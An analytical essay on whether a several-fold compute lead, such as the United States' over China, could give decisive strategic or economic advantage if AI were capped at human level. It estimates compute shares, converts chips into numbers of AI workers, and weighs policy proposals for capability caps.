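# Can a compute lead give decisive strategic advantage if AI is capped at human level?

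## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Suppose two rival states both have AI systems that work as well as a skilled person and no better. The first state has enough chips to run seven million of them at once, and the second has enough to run one million. Does the sevenfold difference give the first state a lasting economic or military advantage, perhaps one so large that the second can never recover?

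Most writing on AI and national power assumes no such cap. It expects the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI to use it to build still better AI, until the growing gap in intelligence gives that state a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the prominence of this argument to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published essays arguing that the United States or its allies should build such AI first. A cap at human level removes the gap in intelligence but leaves a gap in the quantity of AI. Differences in quantity are more familiar, since states have always had different numbers of soldiers, engineers and factories, and those differences have sometimes been decisive but often have not.

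### Compute, workers and the lead

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to train and run models. Its usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's processing speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. An AI worker is one running copy of a model that does the work of a human employee.

A compute lead is the ratio of one actor's usable compute to a rival's. The definition counts usable compute rather than owned compute because the company using the chips is not always their owner. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. One can also state the lead in years. A follower that doubles its compute every year needs about 2.8 years to reach the current level of a leader with seven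 times as much.

Chips are not workers, though. *Counting AGIs*, an attempt to estimate how many human-level systems the world could run, divides the available compute by the compute that one such system needs. Since developers also use chips for research and training, it helps to add the share that goes to inference:

N = sC / c

Here N is the number of AI workers, C the total compute, s the share of it that goes to inference, and c the compute that one worker needs. Comparing a leader (L) with a follower (F) gives

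N_L / N_F = (C_L / C_F) × (s_L / s_F) × (c_F / c_L)

The compute lead is only the first of the three factors on the right. If the leader has seven times as many chips but uses 30 per cent of them for inference, while the follower uses 90 per cent of its own, the lead in workers is 7 × 0.3 / 0.9, or about 2.3. The opening example assumes that the other two factors equal one, but they can differ from one.

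The ratio also doesn't show the scale. *Counting AGIs* points out that a hundred million systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. On that basis, seven million AI workers would add about 5 per cent and one million would add less than 1 per cent. Two economies that differed by so little would have similar output, whatever the ratio between their chips. These estimates count AI labour in worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the output of one full-time human worker.

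### Where a human-level cap would come from

A human-level cap keeps each AI worker's ability at or below a skilled human's. Some people would build it into the AI and others would impose it by law.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposed a blunt version of the first approach. It cited existing estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second, and suggested cutting an AI's computing power for tasks such as arithmetic until it no longer far exceeds people's.

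The London company Conjecture proposed a different kind of design for keeping AI at human level. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for systems that would, for example, play chess well because they reason about it as a good human player does. Such a system copies human thinking rather than neurons. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out a given step, as long as the step does what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture argued that engineers who understand the parts in this way can predict what the whole system is able to do and keep it within human range. As a test, it proposed that replacing the people in any scheme with these systems should not drastically change the scheme's behaviour. The company withheld the technical details, so the case for the design rests on argument, with no published system to check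 it against.

A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) listed further restrictions, which affect the number of AIs and not only their quality. The design avoids "autonomous agents or swarms" and keeps a human in the loop. If the work often has to wait for a person, the supply of supervisors limits the workforce, and a state with seven times the chips may gain rather little from them. When a proposal refers to "human-level AI", readers should therefore check whether it also restricts how many copies may run, and how freely.

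By September 2026, bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The closest to a human-level cap is the American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled later that month. It would permanently prohibit any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress. It is also unclear whether "system" means a single copy of a model or all the copies working together. A million copies of a human-level model might be able to plan things that no single copy could. They would be lawful if each copy counts as a separate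 system, but if they count as one system, the second half of the definition may forbid them, and the cap would then limit the number of copies too.

Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, would go further and prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence, which would leave few AI workers. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose much less. Their post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so they are not fixed at human level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the post does not specify where the first limit should sit or who would check that labs obey it. Altman and Brockman do favour measuring capability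 by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But a perplexity limit would apply to the model and not to the number of copies, so a lab could stay within it and still run as many copies as its chips allowed.

Leading models of late 2026 already exceed people in parts of mathematics, where AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions among the causes of the current alarm. The cap is therefore a limit on what developers can build, not a forecast of where AI will stop. People and AI systems are good at different things, so a worker who is human-level at everything is an idealisation, and the cap would affect some kinds of work more than others. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* noted that people could do many tasks that AI could not, however much inference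 compute it used. A cap imposed today would force developers to hold models back in parts of mathematics but would change nothing in work where models still fall short of people.

### What the cap leaves free

The cap fixes the quality of each worker's thinking, but not how many workers there are, how fast they think, how long they work, what they cost or how well they work together.

A copy that reasons no better than a good engineer may still finish in an hour what takes the engineer a week. Running copies faster takes chips that could otherwise run more copies, so a state can trade number for speed. It could run, say, 700,000 copies at ten times human speed instead of seven million at human speed, though the real tradeoff may be worse. The faster copies are more useful when each step has to wait for the one before, as in much research and in a battle already under way.

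*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, compares a 40-hour human week with the 168 hours a machine can run, which gives the machine 4.2 times as much working time. At that rate, seven million AI workers do the work of about 29 million people and add some 22 per cent to the American workforce instead of 5. Sytsma's assumptions go as high as 16 times a human's output, with a further factor of up to four for greater efficiency. How much of that extra factor a human-level cap allows depends on how strictly the cap is read, since part of it comes from abilities such as perfect recall, which no skilled human has. These multipliers do not change the ratio between the two states, because the follower's machines can run just as long, but they change how much of an advantage that ratio gives.

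Coordination is the hardest of these to quantify. Seven times as many workers won't necessarily produce seven times the output, because output also depends on how well they are organised. A million copies of one model might produce more than a million strangers if organised well, or far less if organised badly.

That leaves cost, which is falling very fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had dropped by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a steeper fall, about 47 per cent a quarter or 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A cap would probably lead developers to put more effort into cutting costs, since they could still sell cheaper AI workers after reaching the limit on capability.

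Suppose that better software lets the same chips run ten times as many workers. If both states have it, the leader's workforce grows from 7 million to 70 million and the follower's from 1 million to 10 million. The ratio is still seven, but the leader's surplus has grown from 6 million workers to 60 million, and AI labour has gone from a negligible part of both economies to a large one. If only the leader has the software, the ratio is 70. If only the follower has it, the follower runs 10 million workers to the leader's 7 million, with a seventh of the chips.

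Canceling a sevenfold lead in this way would take about nine months of software progress at Epoch's rate, and a little over fourteen months at the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues report. Both estimates are too short because they are based on falling prices, which also reflect competition between sellers and cheaper hardware. Only the software part lets a given chip do more. Even so, we can conclude little from a compute lead without knowing who has the efficient software and how long they can keep it to themselves.

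All of this assumes that both states keep the cap. If only one does, counting workers is no longer a fair comparison, because even a large number of competent mathematicians may not find a proof that one better mathematician can see. One-sided caps are also the easiest to enact. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would be an American law and would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. OpenAI makes the same complaint about firms, arguing that only shared rules stop cautious labs from falling behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI says its own pause on training and testing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". The side with fewer chips arguably has the stronger reason to break a shared cap.

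### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to gain one is through military force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers another, in which the country leading in AI grows until everyone else's economy is negligible compared with its own, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

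Complete world domination is a very high bar, and Mateusz stresses that being much more powerful than a rival is not enough to reach it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in all three it failed to get the political result it wanted. These cases don't seem to bear directly on Bostrom's definition, which concerns what a state is able to do, because they show only what a strong state failed to do by means it was willing to use. But domination that a state could impose only by ruinous means would be worth little to it, so the examples still count against anyone who expects a lead in AI to bring world domination on acceptable terms.

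Mateusz treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei's phrase, at least, seems weaker, because a state can have robust military superiority over a rival that can still destroy that state's cities.

Decisive economic advantage is RAND's term for what Sytsma defines as a regime in which AI capability, the use of AI across the economy and the accumulation of capital reinforce one another. An initial lead then widens by itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance on a timescale that matters, unless a large outside shock intervenes. Whether a lead qualifies depends on how it will change, not on its present size. Sytsma gives the example of a technology gap that closes at 14 per cent a year, and so halves in about five years. Because the model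 measures gaps in logarithms, a sevenfold lead on that path falls to about 2.6-fold after five years and 1.6-fold after ten, so it is never decisive despite its initial size. A 20 per cent lead would be decisive if it kept widening and the follower had no means of stopping it.

A state can have one kind of advantage without the other. Sytsma's definition covers the capacity for dominance but not the intention to use it, and a state that has fallen hopelessly behind in income may still have nuclear weapons. The economic kind also matters more under a cap. A binding cap rules out the quality component of an intelligence explosion, the process in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion is one way to gain a decisive economic advantage but not the only one, so the cap alone does not settle the question.

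Most ways of being ahead are weaker than either. A first-mover advantage is a temporary lead from being early. It may fade as the follower buys, copies or builds what the leader has, or it may grow. But Sytsma explicitly says that a decisive economic advantage is not just a large first-mover advantage.

A gap can also stay constant. Forethought gives the example of American output at eight times British output, a factor that remains eight if both economies grow at the same exponential rate. The United States does not dominate Britain in Bostrom's sense, which suggests that a factor of seven need not be decisive, though it helps that the two countries are allies. Stable gaps can be much larger. Sytsma notes that if the follower's catching-up grows stronger as the gap widens, a gap that would otherwise grow forever can settle at a very large but finite size.

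The leader may instead dominate one field and little else. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war against its rivals but only with sizable losses, and another that has a privileged position in negotiations but still has to compromise. AI workers would most likely give the leader dominance in desk work, such as software, design, intelligence analysis and hacking, but seven times as many analysts would not by themselves increase its mining or shipbuilding.

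Judging a real case requires estimating how large the usable compute lead is, how many AI workers it will run, and how much those workers will add to output and research. The next questions are whether the leader could outgrow everyone else, how quickly rivals will catch up, and whether the leader can use its lead to extend it in the meantime. Military power needs a separate judgement, because wealth does not turn into victory at any fixed rate. The final step is to work out what each side has reason to do, given that it expects all this.

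## Measuring the compute lead

Published estimates of the American compute lead over China differ. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, but estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The world's largest data centre, which is American, has 14 times the capacity of one of China's largest. All four figures could be right, because they don't all measure the same thing. Before using a ratio, a reader needs to know whose chips it counts, at what date, and which property of the chips it compares.

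### Chips owned, located and used

A company can own a chip that is located in another country and used by a different company. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates of who owns chips, where they are and who uses them.

China looks weakest when compute is measured by who owns it. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned about 25 per cent, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the five American companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned about 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These five owned about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese owners combined.

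Counting compute by location halves that figure. In estimates released on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This gives the United States a lead of 7.2 to 1. Customs records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The think tank IFP gives a similar American share, roughly 75 per cent.

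China's share is 10 per cent by location but only 5 per cent by ownership, mostly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, about 3 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. The sales listed in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* add about 200,000 more from China's smaller chipmakers. Including both raises China's share by ownership to between 9 and 10 per cent, close to the estimate by location.

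ChinaTalk also estimated the compute that Chinese organisations can use, wherever it is, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 0.46 million were bought legally from abroad, 0.45 million were smuggled, 0.90 million were made in China and 1.03 million were rented in foreign data centres. If Americans could use all the rest of the 20 million, their lead would be about 6 to 1. The 90 per cent range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, which puts the lead between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the rented part comes from a simulation with assumed ranges for each cluster, and ChinaTalk would be surprised if the total were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

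The right way to count chips depends on whether the comparison is for peacetime or a crisis. Rented chips in Malaysia can run AI workers for a Chinese company as well as chips in Shanghai can, so they belong in China's total when comparing economies at peace. In a serious crisis, the host country or the chips' owner could cut off access. China would then have only the roughly 1.8 million chips on its own soil, so counting by location would be more accurate.

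A model's nationality also doesn't determine which country its AI workers serve. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a way to spread. But when a Brazilian firm runs a Chinese model on American-owned chips, the AI workers are working for Brazil.

### What the leading developers use

We need a separate count of the compute each AI developer uses, because the leading labs mostly rent chips and the chips' owners use many of theirs for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released on 9 September, gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. To turn these estimates into shares, we need the number of chips in operation, which is lower than the number sold because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute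 (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips start work one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they start two quarters after.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
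| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |

The five firms together used between 38 and 51 per cent of the chips in operation. No firm's lead over its rivals was close to the United States' lead over China. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, but it may not have led, since the range for Google DeepMind extends well above OpenAI's.

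The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable of these. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the hourly price of an H100, which gave the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable. Its power figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the difference, or the memo might be wrong.

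### One data centre in Inner Mongolia

China publishes much less, so researchers have to rely on satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The number and size of the cooling units on a building show how much heat it can get rid of, and therefore how much power its servers can draw. Moving fans and water vapour show whether it is running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that each working building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older model.

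The Huawei Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the compute at the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3 and 12 per cent allowing for the uncertainty about Horinger alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will bring the site to 104,000 by late December 2026, and that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

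The gap between the countries' largest sites is about twice the gap between their national totals. The national total is the more useful measure for capped AI, because a giant site matters most for training a single very large model, while human-level AI workers on separate tasks can run in many smaller buildings.

Comparing countries by the electricity their data centres use is misleading. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of server power, while OpenAI's fleet gets about 920, so a comparison in megawatts would make Huawei's compute look nearly twice as large as it is relative to OpenAI's.

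### Stock and yearly additions

The stock of compute is everything accumulated so far, and additions are what arrives in a given quarter or year. Additions are now so large that figures for the stock go out of date within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

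The United States has a larger share of new compute than of the existing stock. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's customs data, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, against 72 per cent since 2022. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 per cent by number but about 10 per cent by computing power, because China relies on weaker chips.

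If the leader has a stock L and adds l, while the follower has F and adds f, the new ratio is

(L + l) / (F + f)

If the world has a stock of 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States has 72 and China 10, the American lead is 7.2 to 1. Tripling that stock in a year, as Epoch AI estimates happened in 2025, adds 200 units. If the United States gets 78 per cent of the new units and China 10 per cent, their stocks grow to 228 and 30, and the lead rises slightly to 7.6. If China gets only 5 per cent, its stock grows to 20 and the lead rises to 11.4. The lead is far more sensitive to China's share of new chips, which we know less well, than to the American share.

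### Processing speed and memory

All the figures so far are in H100-equivalents, which measure only processing speed. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. This is a fair measure of what a chip can contribute to training. For inference, which AI workers need, memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data from its memory to its processor) often matters more.

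A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chip must read all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and do about two operations with each. An H100 chip can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 15 milliseconds to read a model of 50 billion parameters stored in one byte each. The arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, so the processor spends over 99 per cent of the time waiting for data.

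Operators get around this by serving many conversations at once, so that one read of the parameters produces a token for each. But each conversation also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chip must reread for every new token and cannot share across conversations. This record is very long for an AI worker that has spent hours on a task. Training avoids this problem because the model processes thousands of tokens of existing text together, so each read supports a lot of arithmetic.

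The H100-equivalent doesn't account for differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, but it has more and better memory and runs models faster, as IFP explains. The H20, which Nvidia designed to meet American export rules, counts as only 0.15. Yet it can read about 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than an H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference.

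China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before their sale stopped in April 2025. They count as 224,000 H100-equivalents by processing speed, but as about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. Counting the H20s by bandwidth raises the compute inside China from 1.8 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If the totals for all other chips are about the same by either measure, the American lead by location falls from 7.2 times to about 4 times. This is probably the largest correction that bandwidth can justify, because an H20 serving many short conversations at once reaches the limit of its processing speed long before an H100 would.

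Some evidence on newer chips points the other way. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates hardware for inference by its memory and the links between chips as well as its speed. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The newest systems are thus better at running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest, and most of them go to the United States. China can no longer count on large supplies of memory-rich H20s, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has a 73-fold disadvantage in usable high-bandwidth memory this year. Measuring by memory therefore probably shrinks the lead in existing chips but widens it in new ones.

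Rated performance may also overstate what Chinese chips can do on either measure. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers may get less out of the chips than the specifications suggest.

### Turning a ratio into years

People often find "two years behind" easier to grasp than "seven to one". Suppose the follower's stock grows by a factor g each year. It reaches the leader's present level after t years, where F × gᵗ = L. Solving for t gives

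t = ln(L / F) / ln g

If the compute ratio is 7.2 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the lead is t = ln 7.2 / ln 2.5, or about 2.2 years.

The 2.5 is Epoch AI's estimate, published on 29 October 2026, of the annual growth since 2024 in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The total stock of computing power has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate. Using 3.3 instead of 2.5 shortens the lead to 1.7 years for the same chips. The choice of ratio matters as much. At 2.5-fold growth, the 14 to 1 lead in ownership is 2.9 years and the 4 to 1 lead by bandwidth is 1.5 years.

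It is also easy to misread what the number means. A follower that is 2.2 years behind will in 2.2 years have what the leader has now. By then the leader will have moved on, and if both grow at the same rate the ratio will still be 7.2. To draw level, the follower has to grow faster, and the time it needs is

T = ln(L / F) / (ln g_F − ln g_L)

If both countries' compute stocks grow at the same rate, the follower never catches up. If China's stock grows 3.3-fold a year and America's grows 2.5-fold, China would reach the present American level in 1.7 years but would need about 7 years to draw level. If the rates were swapped, China would reach today's American level in 2.2 years, but by then America's stock would have gone from 7.2 times China's to about 13 times. A lead measured in years therefore describes the past and present, and can be used as a forecast only with an assumption about both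 growth rates.

Small differences in growth rates add up quickly. Epoch AI works through a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. The trend could not continue much longer, because there would be too few chips left for them to rent from others.

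### Common errors

Adding the chips companies own to the chips companies use counts rented chips twice. Epoch AI's ownership data lists rented chips under the cloud company, so Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents already appear in the totals for Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other suppliers. When Epoch AI estimates use, it subtracts the capacity that a parent company rents to others, so Google DeepMind's figure excludes the chips Google rents to Anthropic. Some chips are hard to assign to one user, such as those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI can't redirect these chips to research, but including them could raise its total by up to a quarter.

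Official data on China, by contrast, tends to understate its capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese capacity include only verified systems and are lower bounds. Smuggling alone could change the ratio substantially. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

Another mistake is to treat a bloc as one actor. About 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is in neither the United States nor China, and counting all of it on the American side would raise the lead from 7.2 to 9 times China's compute. But many of the countries that hold it rent to Chinese customers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that the world's democracies pool their supply, but they have not yet done so.

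Even a single country may not be able to pool its compute, because its government may be able to tax companies but not direct how they use their chips. Parrack considers a case in which China pools its compute and the United States cannot. The fair comparison might then be between China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the 1.7 million that OpenAI uses, which would put China ahead.

Many AI chips are used for things other than running AI workers. Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, roughly half of Meta's went to choosing posts and advertisements. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Owners could switch much of this compute to running AI workers, but they would lose advertising revenue, cloud customers or progress on their next model. The lead in workers therefore depends partly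 on which country is more willing to accept these losses.

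## Converting chips into a number of AI workers

A sevenfold lead in chips could mean 700,000 AI workers against 100,000, or seven billion against one billion. The absolute numbers hardly matter when comparing only AI workers, but they matter a great deal once we add human workers, because China has more than four times as many as the United States.

### The formula and its terms

The number of running copies is N = sC / c, as before. Two more terms turn copies into worker-equivalents:

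W = (sC / c) × u × h

Utilisation, u, is the share of time that copies have useful work to do, and h is the number of hours a copy can run for each hour a person works. If the copy never stops or has to wait for a human, and the person works a 40-hour week, h is 168/40, or 4.2.

The hardest term to estimate is c, the compute that one worker needs. It depends on how many tokens the work takes, how many operations each token takes, and how much of a chip's rated speed the operator gets in practice. For example, if a model needs 200 billion operations per token, an H100 running at 10 per cent of its rated speed produces about 1,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 120 workers if matching a person takes 8 tokens a second, but fewer than four if it takes 280.

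Neither number is far-fetched. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, and converted a human workday into tokens in two ways. The first used thinking speed. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours (8 a second). The second used the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. It needed between 100,000 and 1 million, so a human day equals 0.8 to 8 million tokens by this method. The top of that range is 33 times the thinking-speed figure. The right number also varies with the work, since GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a human translator's thinking would amount to. The other parts of c are less uncertain, but still not well known. Epoch AI allowed 5 to 30 per cent for the share of rated speed and 100 to 600 billion operations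 for each GPT-5 token, so the top of each range is six times the bottom.

The share of compute that goes to inference, s, was about 44 per cent at OpenAI in that estimate. A binding cap would remove one of the main reasons to use the rest for training, so s could rise.

Utilisation depends on demand, and forecasts of demand differ. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put growth in demand for tokens at roughly tenfold a year and growth in the capacity to supply them at 3.4-fold. At those rates, nearly every chip would be busy. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) leaves open whether there will be enough work for all the agents that the next two years' chips could run.

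Most of this uncertainty cancels when we divide one country's number of AI workers by the other's, because both can run similar models and the same uncertain conversion from tokens to hours of human work applies to both. It no longer cancels when we add human workers to each country's total. The number of humans is fixed, so how much they matter depends on the size of the AI workforce.

### Why the published estimates differ

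Forecasters first based their estimates on training runs, because they knew little about the labs' total compute. A developer that has just trained a model has the chips to run it, and the size of the training run indicates roughly how many. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this method to GPT-4. If training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, OpenAI's chips could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, that is 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

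The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens a second count as one person's work and how much of the model each token uses. If GPT-4 had been human-level, this method would have given about 52,000 workers, assuming that a person equals 13 tokens a second and each token uses the whole model. It would have given 5.9 million workers assuming that a person equals 1.2 tokens a second, the speed of an average typist, and each token uses a tenth of the model.

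The method also assumes that the developer uses only the chips from one training run. A company whose AI could do any desk job would have strong reason to rent more. It is unclear how many more it could get, because rivals would be bidding for the same chips and a government might require the AI to stay at secure sites.

By October 2025 Epoch AI could estimate token output directly from OpenAI's inference chips. It put these at 480,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. It checked this against usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, makes 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. That gives 80 million workers at 240,000 tokens per worker per day, or 2.4 to 24 million at 800,000 to 8 million tokens. The combined estimate had a median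 of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

All of these estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. They already include the extra hours AI works each day, because the calculation compares 24 hours of OpenAI's output with an eight-hour human day. Multiplying the 7 million by 4.2 would therefore count those hours twice. Adding weekends, which the 7 million leaves out, brings the figure to just under 10 million.

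Some older estimates instead divided compute by the processing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same OpenAI chips would support only about 100,000 workers, roughly 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. Counting tokens seems the better method, because the brain figure is very uncertain and a model doesn't have to work the way a brain does to do the same task.

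#### How context length changes the count

Epoch AI's May 2026 study of the compute crunch shows how much the number of AI workers depends on the kind of work they do. Epoch modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A rack of 72 GB200s takes about 0.87 seconds to answer a single 8,000-token request with 1,000 tokens, and it spends nearly all of that time reading the model from memory. If it serves 870 such conversations at once, it finishes all the answers in 1.3 seconds. Each conversation runs a third slower, but the rack's total output is almost 600 times higher. Beyond 870 conversations, the processors are fully occupied, and doubling the number of conversations halves the speed of each.

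This mechanism lets an operator trade the number of AI workers against their speed. On a crowded rack, the operator can exchange one for the other at an even rate. To get the very fastest workers, the operator has to leave the rack nearly empty, giving up hundreds of workers for a modest gain in speed.

Longer requests each use more of the rack's capacity. At 25,000 tokens, only 130 conversations fill it. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs on real hardware and got the outputs below. The last column divides them by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch thought users would accept, to give the maximum number of simultaneous sessions.

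| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output (tokens a second) | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Every row uses the same chips and model, but the number of sessions varies by a factor of 40. The bottom row is probably the closest to an economy of AI workers, because an AI worker in the middle of a long project has to keep a lot of text in context.

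#### The estimate for chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye describe how Epoch AI made the latest estimate. Epoch AI took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is a single session running nonstop on the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code. The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. Unlike the figure of 7 million, this range doesn't account for agents working longer hours than people. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

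The number of agents depends even more on the choice of model than that range suggests. For the same chips, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run.

These figures set both s and u to one, which assumes that every chip runs agents and every agent always has work. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the 33 to 171 million agents become 7 to 34 million. Some hardware will also arrive late, and Epoch AI cautions that some chips it counts as shipped may never be installed.

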